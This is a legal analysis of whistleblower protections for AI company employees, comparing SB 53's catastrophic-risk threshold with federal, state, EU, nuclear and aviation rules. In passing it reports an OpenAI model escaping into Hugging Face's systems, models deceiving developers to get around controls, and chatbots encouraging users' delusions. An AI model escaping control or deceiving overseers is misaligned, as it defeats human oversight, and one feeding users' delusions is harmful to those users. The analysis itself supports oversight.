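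The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, rejected her argument because reasonable people could disagree about the policy she was criticising. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board, held that the Board had wrongly applied a test meant for allegations of gross mismanagement. An employee who reports a danger to health or safety does not lose protection merely because her report also involves a policy dispute.

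The case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit two years later. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court listed factors that help decide whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and what its consequences would be. Likelihood and timing affect whether the danger is specific, while the consequences affect whether it is substantial. The law does not protect a report of a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions." A harm likely to occur soon counts for much more than one in the distant future. The court quoted with approval the Board's exclusion of any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" with no link to a specific person, place or object.

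The court applied this test to Chambers's statement that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, and that the road now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. It found the statement protected because more accidents are a serious danger to the public, she had given a specific cause, and the harm was not speculative, since it had already happened.

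Chambers lost on her statement that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. She argued that it was part of her overall warning, since the lack of money caused the staff shortages and the shortages caused the danger. The court disagreed because the budget figure did not itself reveal a danger. An AI employee could run into the same problem if she reported only that her company had halved its safety team's computing budget. She would need to identify the danger that the cut created.

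Other cases cited by the court involved similarly concrete hazards. An Air Force employee reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood. An Army body armor designer warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones in his design instructions, so soldiers who relied on the armor could die. In the case closest to AI safety work, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to make people without the right education and experience responsible for safety management. She did not need to wait for an accident, but the court had decided only that her allegations were detailed enough for the Board to hear her case.

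According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, employees who succeeded had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm." Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts do not require a catastrophe, since Chambers won with a disclosure about traffic accidents. But removing the casualty figure would still leave the requirement that harm be likely, which matters a great deal for AI because many of the gravest warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet.

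The employee Bullock and Arnold describe would probably meet the test, since she has evaluation results for a particular model the company has already released. A researcher who believes AI systems will probably escape human control within a decade would probably fail it, even though she fears a far larger disaster.

The result is harder to predict for an employee who thinks her company's next model, due in six months, will be able to help novices make a biological weapon. The harm would be grave and fairly near, but it depends on how training turns out, whether the safeguards fail and whether someone with bad intentions uses the model. A judge used to cases about sandblasting might call the danger speculative. Her case would be much stronger if she had test results showing that the current model can already do most of the steps.

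Courts could read Grassley's wording strictly or loosely. The bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose," which perhaps requires less certainty than the federal employee cases do. But "failure to appropriately respond" could bring back the problem that the Federal Circuit removed for Chambers. Employers could argue that the appropriate response to a danger is a management decision, and that an employee should lose if reasonable people could disagree with her. That argument would undercut much of the danger rule, because experts on AI risk often disagree. Federal Circuit decisions do not bind the courts that would hear most private-sector cases, so those courts could adopt a stricter or looser reading.

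### New York's rule for private employers

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law already applies a similar test to private companies. Before 2022, the law generally protected an employee only if she reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since then, it has protected her if she reasonably believes she is reporting either a violation or such a danger.

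New York's danger rule is simpler than Grassley's because it does not require the employer to have failed to respond to the danger. The tester who warned her manager on Monday about the water treatment plant would meet it by reporting a danger posed by her employer's activity. However, New York's section 740 does not mention national security, and an employee usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger to the public. Grassley's bill would let her go straight to the government.

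Section 740 applies across industries, so private employers in New York have operated for several years under a danger standard that sets no minimum number of casualties. That makes it harder to argue that such a standard works only for government agencies, although it does not show how courts would apply it to a dangerous capability in an AI model.

### Arguments for the standard

Sayidali and colleagues rely mainly on the standard's long history. Federal law has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers for decades, so courts would not be interpreting a new standard. This is a good answer to the charge that the bill is radical, but it is less reassuring for an AI employee because the existing cases are mostly about physical hazards that someone could see or measure.

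A better argument is that a lower threshold covers harms that affect people one at a time. Legal 500 gives the example of chatbots that encourage users' delusions and contribute to mental health crises. Even if such a chatbot harmed hundreds of people, they would probably not all be victims of a single incident, so SB 53's threshold would be hard to reach. Under Grassley's bill, if the company had not dealt with the danger properly, an employee with evidence that the chatbot had already harmed users could describe the kind of public health danger courts find most convincing.

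Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. It is unclear whether OpenAI retaliated, but concerns about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's threshold, however well founded.

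The bill's sponsors emphasise what the government doesn't know. Coons said he had long worried about "how much more tech companies know about the risks and harms of their products" than regulators, researchers and the public. Luskin supports this point with figures on fraud, noting that whistleblower tips accounted for around 70% of the civil funds the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. This is good evidence that insiders can tell the government things it would not otherwise learn, but weak evidence for a particular danger threshold, because fraud is already illegal and people who report it can receive part of the money recovered.

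Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, has also endorsed Grassley's bill. In a statement released by Sen. Chris Coons's office, Encode's Sunny Gandhi called the bill a "vital safety valve" and said it would help national security concerns reach regulators before they led to preventable harm. The endorsement suggests that at least one of SB 53's main supporters accepted the catastrophic threshold as a compromise and did not think a lower one would be dangerous.

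### Vagueness, over-reporting and secrets

The most obvious objection to the standard is that nobody can tell in advance what it covers. Trade groups in California called the terms of SB 53's danger rule "inherently subjective" even though that rule includes figures, which Grassley's bill does not.

Chambers's case supports this complaint. An administrative judge found none of her statements protected. After the first appeal, one Board member would have protected two of the three statements in the charge about her public remarks, and the other would have protected none. The Federal Circuit found one protected and did not need to decide about the others. Chambers waited more than six years after the article for that ruling, and the court then sent the case back for the Board to reconsider whether her dismissal was justified anyway. Such a long and uncertain process would encourage few employees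 to speak out.

Vagueness is a fair criticism of danger rules in general, but it is a poor reason to prefer California's SB 53, which uses almost the same vague phrase. Employees under SB 53 have to show a "specific and substantial danger" and also a catastrophic risk, which means forecasting casualties or property damage. The reasonable belief requirement gives employees under either law some room for error.

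A low threshold could also produce too many reports. Grassley's bill would cover warnings about hospital software, self-driving trucks, chatbots and frontier models, and agencies with few AI specialists might struggle to pick out the important ones. But the bill only forbids retaliation. It does not require an agency to investigate every report, and it offers no financial reward that might attract weak claims. The *Chambers* factors should also exclude warnings about remote or ill-defined dangers. If the number of reports is a serious concern, Congress could keep the lower threshold but limit the danger rule to frontier developers.

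A lower threshold would also let employees disclose confidential information about smaller dangers. Grassley's bill limits this risk by protecting only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company. It would not protect an AI researcher who called the Washington Post, as Chambers did. Some risk of leaks would remain, because the bill has no confidentiality rules and nothing in it would stop a member of Congress from repeating a company's secrets. SB 53, by contrast, exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

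For employees, the bigger problem may be that the bill protects too few disclosures of secrets. It covers only a "lawful act," and the immunity in federal trade secret law applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. If an employee gives a regulator confidential test results that show a danger but no illegality, her company could argue that she unlawfully disclosed a trade secret and that the bill therefore does not protect her.

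The bill calls an inadequate response to danger an "AI violation," but it uses the term only to describe what employees may report. It does not make the response illegal, so an employee who relied on the term would have a weak argument. She would do better to argue that Congress could not have meant to protect reports of danger while leaving the evidence unprotected. The bill prevents companies from using contracts to waive an employee's rights, which should stop most confidentiality agreements from blocking a protected report, but it does not mention trade secret law. Congress could solve the problem by extending the existing trade secret immunity to reports of danger.

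### The other federal proposals and their progress

Grassley's bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labor in May 2025, and Congress had not passed it by early November 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 3460, which went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

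In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a roll-call vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 reports the attempt but not whether anyone objected. Its 5 November article describes the bill as still pending, so the attempt evidently failed.

Grassley and Coons had also tried to attach whistleblower protections to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. They submitted their amendment, SA 6115, on 24 June, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026). Here that means the amendment is waiting for a senator to call it up, not that the Senate had rejected it. But it was one of more than 200 amendments on that day's list, and most amendments to the defense bill never get a vote.

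Sayidali and colleagues describe the protections in SA 6115 as "nearly identical" to those in Grassley's bill, S. 1792, so the amendment presumably has the same danger threshold. They also say that the amendment strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a much larger proposal, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June. Section 113 is titled "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers," the same heading that Grassley's bill uses for its main section. Obernolte also sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may have reused its text, but the shared heading does not establish that section 113 has the same danger threshold.

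Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that sponsors divided the draft into several bills because it was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft's rules for frontier models became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

The FRONTIER Act appears to have no whistleblower protection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes all nine sections without mentioning any. The bill uses a catastrophic threshold, with SB 53's figures and single-incident requirement, to decide what developers must assess and when the government can intervene. Its definition also includes help in developing a "cyber weapon," which might cover a model that helps people attack infrastructure, but an employee could not use the definition to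 claim protection.

This omission matters because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, and a verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The bill would not protect an employee who went to the Secretary because she thought her company and its verifier had both missed the danger.

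The sponsors may have left whistleblowers out because employment law belongs to a different House committee, which already has H.R. 3460. If so, Congress would have to pass that bill too, or combine the two. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the separate bills for a possible floor vote in December.

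### Would federal preemption displace SB 53?

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt some state laws. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the transparency of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations." Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the laws Section 9 targets.

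SB 53's danger rule would probably survive. Section 9 defines transparency as disclosure "by a developer," and incident reporting as reporting by a developer. But a whistleblower is an employee who discloses information the developer may want to hide. A ban on firing that employee does not require the developer to publish, audit or report anything.

A company could argue that SB 53's whistleblower section is preempted. The sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a whole, without an exception for that section. Section 9's exception for general laws would not apply, because SB 53 targets AI developers. But a court would still have to find a preempted subject that includes retaliation, and none obviously does.

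SB 53's separate protection for reports of broken transparency rules would lose most of its value if California could no longer enforce those rules. But the FRONTIER Act would create similar duties under federal law, including a duty for large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Employees could report breaches of those duties under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which, like New York's section 740, would not be preempted because it is a general employment law.

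The FRONTIER Act gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish and follow a federal safety framework, but section 9 has no delayed start date. California might therefore be unable to enforce its own framework rules for at least a year before the federal ones applied. An employee who reported during that gap that her company had ignored its framework might be unable to point to any enforceable duty it had broken. A court could avoid this result by reading "new" obligations to mean only those that states adopt after the FRONTIER Act passes, but that would leave SB 53 fully in force, which the sponsors plainly do not want.

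Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models. That preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the preemption in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. The draft also included a whistleblower section, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, covered employees in California would probably keep their danger rule with its catastrophic threshold, and private-sector AI employees in most other states would still have no danger rule. Grassley's bill has no preemption clause, so passing it too would let California employees rely on the lower federal threshold while keeping their rights under SB 53.

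## The case for protecting reports whatever the stakes

Under both SB 53's danger rule and Grassley's bill, an employee has to judge how serious a danger is before she can tell whether the law protects her report. Legislatures could spare her that judgement by giving developers specific duties and protecting anyone who reports a breach, which California has already done to some extent. Or they could protect any reasonable safety concern, however small. Federal law treats nuclear and airline workers in much the same way, and the "Right to Warn" signatories asked their employers for something similar.

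### The duties in SB 53

SB 53's transparency rules give employees several things to check that don't involve forecasting deaths. The text published by the California Legislature imposes these duties:

| Duty | Which frontier developers owe it | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large ones | Skipping a test that the framework requires |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large ones | Dropping a safeguard without announcing it |
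| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | Leaving out an assessment with bad results |
| Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large ones | Sending nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | All | Concealing an incident |
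| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All | Claiming that a model passed a test it failed |
| Make no such statement about compliance with the framework | Large ones | Claiming to have run a required test that nobody ran |

Any employee may report a suspected breach of these duties. Section 1107.1 gives covered employees an express right to do so and preserves everyone else's right under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that, for the first time, employees can correct a company's statements about its own framework, although they have no explicit protection if they do so in public.

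An early draft of SB 53 protected reports of misleading statements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, welcomed this provision in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, its comment on the draft, as an answer to "safety theater," in which companies advertise safeguards they have not built.

The duties apply to few companies, however. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Others may qualify, since companies often keep their training compute secret. Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, so an employee of a smaller one could safely report a concealed incident, but the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under the act.

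### One report, step by step

Suppose a software engineer at a large frontier developer has no responsibility for safety incidents, so she is not a covered employee and cannot use the danger rule. Her company's published framework states that outside biologists will test each new model's safeguards before release, and that the company will fix and retest any safeguard that fails. She learns from the test logs that a safeguard failed and that nobody retested it. The company releases the model anyway, with a transparency report stating that it completed all the testing in its framework.

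She first matches the facts to a duty. The company promised a repeat test in its framework, the logs contain no record of one, and SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework. She also needs to check that her copy is current, because the company has 30 days to publish a change and may already have dropped the promise.

The transparency report may be a separate breach if it misleads readers about compliance. This allegation is harder to support because SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the person who wrote the report relied on a colleague's mistaken email, the statement might be lawful, but the missing test would still be a breach.

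Her belief then has to be reasonable. If the biologists repeated the test but recorded it somewhere she could not see, she could still have had reasonable cause to believe they hadn't repeated it. She would have a weaker case if she had looked at one incomplete folder and asked nobody.

Next she chooses whom to tell. Section 1102.5 lets her report to the right people inside the company or to any government agency. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this includes the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports but is not a listed recipient of employees' reports of catastrophic risk.

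She also has to decide what to attach to her report. Section 1102.5, as reproduced in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), exempts employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. The company might invoke this exception if she handed over the full test results. She could reply that the federal trade secret immunity applies, since she was reporting a suspected violation to the government in confidence. But she could avoid most of that argument by quoting the public framework and stating that the second test never happened. A covered employee has less to worry about, since section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception.

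If the Attorney General agrees with a whistleblower that her company broke the law, he can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A report under the danger rule lacks this advantage. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, however alarming the danger.

The engineer never had to estimate how many people the model might kill. Section 1102.5 would also have protected her if she had refused to take part in the release, provided the release would have broken the law. SB 53's danger rule protects disclosures but not refusals.

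### Where the threshold returns

The engineer's case is easy because her company made a precise promise and broke it. Many of SB 53's duties are less useful to employees because the Legislature defined them in terms of catastrophic risk.

The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example works for a company that misdescribed test results showing that its model could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the company could answer that it misled the public only about a smaller risk. She would have a stronger case if the company's framework had promised particular safeguards against cyberattacks, because she could report the broken promise without showing how much damage might follow. The company might still argue that it must comply only with the parts of the framework that deal with catastrophic risk, since SB 53 defines a framework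 as protocols for managing those risks. A court could well reject that argument, but the employee would have to risk her job before knowing whether it would.

The duty to report incidents has a lower threshold in one respect. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person suffers a bodily injury, the company must tell the state, but only after the injury has occurred. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm." The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

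OpenAI's model does not seem to have injured anyone when it escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Unless the model's conduct fell within that exception, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident, so an employee who complained about the missing report would not have been identifying a breach.

An employee may also report a violation before it has happened. A company that has 15 days to report an incident has not broken the law on day five, but an employee who goes to the state that early may not know whether the company has filed, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, which would at least prevent some needless complaints.

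A more basic objection is that a company's duties cover only the risks somebody foresaw. If a model develops a dangerous ability that the company's published safety framework does not mention, the company can follow every procedure in the framework and still release the model recklessly. An employee who noticed the danger would have no breach to report.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing broad duties. SB 53 requires a framework to address ten subjects, including models that circumvent oversight during internal use. But the company need only describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a vague description is hard to breach. The company can also rewrite the framework. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. Protecting reports of broken duties is therefore useful alongside a danger rule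 but would replace it poorly.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York have both copied much of SB 53, but only Illinois copied its whistleblower section. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It protects covered employees who report any breach of the act or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which it defines with the same figures as California.

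The catastrophic threshold may matter very little in Illinois. The state's general Whistleblower Act already has a danger rule that covers any employee and sets no minimum number of casualties. An employee in Chicago who feared that a model would kill ten people could rely on that rule instead of SB 315's. If she is a covered employee, SB 315 mainly adds practical help, such as an anonymous reporting channel at large developers and a ban on contracts that prevent protected reports.

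SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against employees who disclose "in good faith any violation" of the new law. The Act's general protections cover reports to public bodies, government agencies and supervisors, but the new provision does not name a recipient, so an employee could argue that it covers a report to a newspaper. Her employer could argue that the provision protects only disclosures of actual violations, not honest mistakes. Neither reading affects reports to government agencies, because the Act already protects employees who make them in the good faith belief that their employer has broken state law.

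SB 315's own whistleblower section looks difficult to enforce. The act creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the conduct that can lead to a civil penalty. A fired employee would probably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead. The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 does not deal with reports. A court might correct the error, but employees who want confidentiality can't be sure that it would.

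According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois whistleblower rules begin in 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. For the first year, an employee could report a concealed incident but could not allege a breach of the state's duty to follow a framework. From 2028, she could also report that her company had withheld records from its independent auditor.

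The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates duties much like California's, effective 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, though an earlier version did. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) said in May 2025 that the bill would protect employees who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm."

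Lawyers and analysts disagree about when that section was removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an earlier amendment to the bill, while Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists it among the changes in the 2026 amendment.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, which Davis Polk, a law firm, counts as a notable difference from California. That comparison could mislead employees, because the act leaves rights under other laws intact. From 2027, an employee in New York can report a breach of the act under section 740 of the New York Labor Law. She can also use that section's danger rule, so she arguably has better protection than most AI employees in California.

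Breaches may also be easier to identify in New York, where a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. The state's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, which partly answers the objection about unforeseen risks.

Attorney General Letitia James has already issued an industry-wide alert encouraging workers who know of "unsafe or illegal conduct" at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The enforcement powers described in the briefing all concern breaches of law, including data security and hacking statutes, so it is less clear what her office could do about conduct that is unsafe but legal.

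### The European Union

The European Union also relies on duties, but ties them to a much broader idea of harm. The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to breaches of that act. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach, but she does not have to show a minimum level of harm.

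Under the directive, a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. This would help an employee whose company had found a loophole, but there would still have to be a rule whose purpose the company was defeating.

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," which it defines to include large-scale effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of casualties. These companies must also report serious incidents, which can include a single death. Protection for employees who report breaches of rules like these covers many dangers far below California's threshold. This breadth makes the protection somewhat less clear, because an employee may find it harder to decide whether her company has adequately reduced a systemic risk than whether it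 has skipped a test.

Protection also depends on national law. Member states had until December 2021 to implement the directive, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them for missing the deadline. Some national laws protect reports of almost any illegality, while others list the statutes they cover. If a country's list omits the AI Act, an employee there might have to persuade a court that Article 87 protects her anyway.

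The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, in any official EU language. The tool was open for more than eight months before the directive covered breaches of the AI Act, so people who used it then had to rely on anonymity or on protection under other EU laws. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send the AI Office useful evidence, but European employment law would probably not stop her American employer from firing her.

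### Small concerns in nuclear plants and airlines

American nuclear law comes closer to protecting any reasonable safety concern. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees who report alleged violations of nuclear safety law. It also covers employees who take part in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of that law, and the Labor Department and the courts have used this clause to protect ordinary complaints to supervisors.

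In *Bechtel Construction Co. v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), a nuclear plant worker had repeatedly questioned his foreman about the procedure for handling tools that might be contaminated with radiation. He had not predicted an accident or gone to a regulator. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, applying an earlier version of section 211, held that his questions were a protected complaint. His concern would have fallen far below SB 53's threshold.

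Aviation workers have similar protection under a 2000 statute known as AIR21. In *Luder v. Continental Airlines* (2012), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board found that the law protected a first officer's report of turbulence on an earlier flight, which he had insisted on making so that mechanics would inspect the aircraft. He did not need to show that the turbulence had damaged the plane, let alone that it would crash.

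AIR21 covers only information about suspected violations of aviation safety rules. It reaches small problems because the Federal Aviation Administration has rules about so many of them. A pilot who worries about a missing log entry can usually find a regulation that requires the entry. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for giving developers detailed duties than for abolishing the severity threshold. An AI employee with an equally minor worry about a model's safeguards will often find no rule to cite. To give her the same protection, a legislature would have to write far more rules for AI or protect her concern without requiring a violation.

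The best reason to protect reports whatever the stakes is that serious problems can look trivial at first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative observes that something catastrophic may initially just "look odd" to a researcher. If employees wait until they can describe a disaster, their companies may lose the chance to fix the problem easily. The Initiative wanted California to lower the threshold, not abolish it, and to protect anyone who reports in good faith, even if the danger later turns out to be too small to qualify.

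### Weak reports

If the law protected every reasonable concern, regulators would probably receive more reports that lead nowhere. The AI Whistleblower Initiative accepts that California had to balance this problem against the need for protection, but replies that only "hundreds or low thousands" of people are in a position to report the risks SB 53 covers. That is a good answer for a law limited to frontier developers, but a poor one for a law as broad as Grassley's bill.

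Other limits on which reports are protected would remain if the severity threshold were removed. In *American Nuclear Resources v. Department of Labor* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected a nuclear worker's claim and held that a protected report must implicate safety "definitively and specifically." Under a similar rule, an AI researcher could lose protection if she told her manager only that the company was moving too fast, but keep it if she identified the safeguard that had failed.

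The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs inspectors who can quickly tell whether a complaint about contaminated tools matters. California's Attorney General has no comparable staff for AI, and the Initiative's first recommendation on SB 53 was to give his office the technical capacity to evaluate complex claims. Nuclear safety is also fairly well defined, whereas people use "AI safety" for anything from offensive chatbot answers to human extinction. A law that protected any reasonable safety concern without defining "safety" could turn ordinary product disagreements into employment disputes.

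A legislature could deal with much of this by treating internal and external reports differently. It could protect any reasonable safety concern that an employee raises with her managers, who can assess it without trade secrets leaving the company, and keep a severity threshold for reports to the government about dangers that break no law. But if her managers ignored a moderate danger that broke no law, she would still have no protection for reporting it to the government.

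## Can an employee tell whether a risk is grave enough?

An employee who reports that her company skipped a promised test can check her claim against a document. To use SB 53's danger rule, she has to estimate how much harm a model might do and how likely that harm is, sometimes before anyone outside the company has used the model. Critics of the catastrophic threshold expect this difficulty to keep many employees from reporting. Defenders answer that she needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, so a well-founded estimate protects her even if it proves wrong. That standard helps an employee who overestimates the harm, but not one who correctly estimates that a model could kill 40 people, because that number is below the law's threshold.

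### Would the threshold keep employees quiet?

The Institute for Law & AI calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and worries that it will deter whistleblowers, because AI risks are novel and probabilistic and their potential harm is extremely hard to estimate. On the Institute's reading, an employee could not report a danger of 49 deaths to the government even if her company was ignoring it. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove, and expects companies to argue in court for narrow readings of each qualification. She points out that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial wrongdoing without setting a minimum dollar amount.

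These are predictions, since Luskin wrote about two weeks after Newsom signed the law and the Institute wrote within weeks of its taking effect. Some evidence should be available from January 2027. According to the text published by the California Legislature, the Attorney General must then start publishing a yearly anonymized summary of covered employees' reports, though the summary can't include employees who decided not to report.

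SB 53's belief standard is ordinary, although Luskin objects that requiring more than a good faith belief departs from standard whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 also requires "reasonable cause to believe," and Grassley's bill, which she prefers, requires a reasonable belief. SB 53 is unusual because its danger rule requires an employee to judge the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. Few lawyers could help her with that, whereas a lawyer can help her judge whether somebody broke a law, as section 1102.5 requires.

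Critics of the threshold make some of the best arguments for the reasonable cause standard. The Institute calls the standard whistleblower-friendly, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative says it accounts for the uncertainty of AI risks and the fact that managers often know more than employees. But in its comment on an early draft, the Initiative asked whether the law would protect a researcher who had reasonable cause to believe only that the damage could reach $500 million.

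The enacted text is fairly clear that protection depends on what the researcher believed when she reported. If she had good grounds to fear an attack on a power grid causing $2 billion in damage, the rule protects her even if later analysis cut the figure to $500 million. It does not protect her if she expected $500 million in damage and few casualties from the start, even if she was right. The law therefore gives employees a reason to describe the worst outcome they can defend.

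### How courts judge a reasonable belief

Courts generally ask whether the worker actually held the belief and whether a reasonable person in her position could have held it. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a case about a federal employee, the Federal Circuit asked what a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board compared the worker with a reasonable person of the same training and experience. Grassley's bill would send complaints to the Labor Department first, so the Board's approach would matter. That approach could help or hurt an AI researcher, because expertise gives a fear more weight but also raises expectations. A virologist's fear of a pathogen deserves more weight than an accountant's,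 but she would also be expected to notice flaws in the test that an accountant might miss.

Employers contest whether a worker's belief was reasonable. In *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a case in the New York state courts, the company argued that a worker's claim under section 740 failed because she could not establish a reasonable belief that it had broken the law. Keeping a record of her reasons before she reports could help an employee answer that argument.

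SB 53's threshold took effect in January 2026, so courts have had little time to interpret it, and retaliation cases can take years, as Teresa Chambers's did. The interpretations here are based on the statute's text and on rulings about older laws, and a court could reject them.

An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material *risk* of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, not that this will happen. This helps employees more than the critics allow. Suppose a company internally forecasts a 5% chance that someone will use its model in an attack with more than 50 casualties, and considers a much smaller attack far likelier. The most likely outcome is below the threshold, but an employee can still report the 5% risk if a court would call it material.

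An employee's best evidence is probably evaluation results, because they concern a particular model and other experts can check them. But they show what a model can do, and she also needs grounds for thinking the harm would be large enough. If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, she might cite past attacks. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, so her case could depend on how many of the injuries a court would count as serious.

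An employee's company may already have identified which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for those capabilities. If a model has crossed one of the thresholds, she can cite her employer's own framework, and the company would find it awkward to call her belief unreasonable. She has less to rely on if the thresholds are vague.

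An internal forecast would help an employee's case most if the people responsible for forecasting produced it and explained their assumptions. Colleagues' opinions are weaker evidence. The court in *Lachance* held that an employee's purely subjective view is not enough, even if other employees share it. Her colleagues' agreement would add a great deal if each had read the test logs and reached the same conclusion, but little if they only felt uneasy. If the safety team has examined her concern and rejected it, her belief may still be reasonable, but she will need to explain what the team missed.

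The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted the state to set up an advisory service to help employees judge the scale of a risk before reporting it, and to protect those consultations. SB 53 doesn't provide such a service. An employee who shows confidential results to an outside biologist to check her estimate is taking a risk, because the biologist isn't among the people the danger rule lets her report to.

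### The good-faith mismatch

SB 53 sets a looser standard for internal reporting than for protection from retaliation. Under section 1107.1(e), a large frontier developer must let a covered employee report anonymously inside the company if she "believes in good faith" that her information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk. But section 1107.1(a) forbids retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee whose belief is honest but has no real grounds may therefore use the internal channel, but section 1107.1(a) does not protect her.

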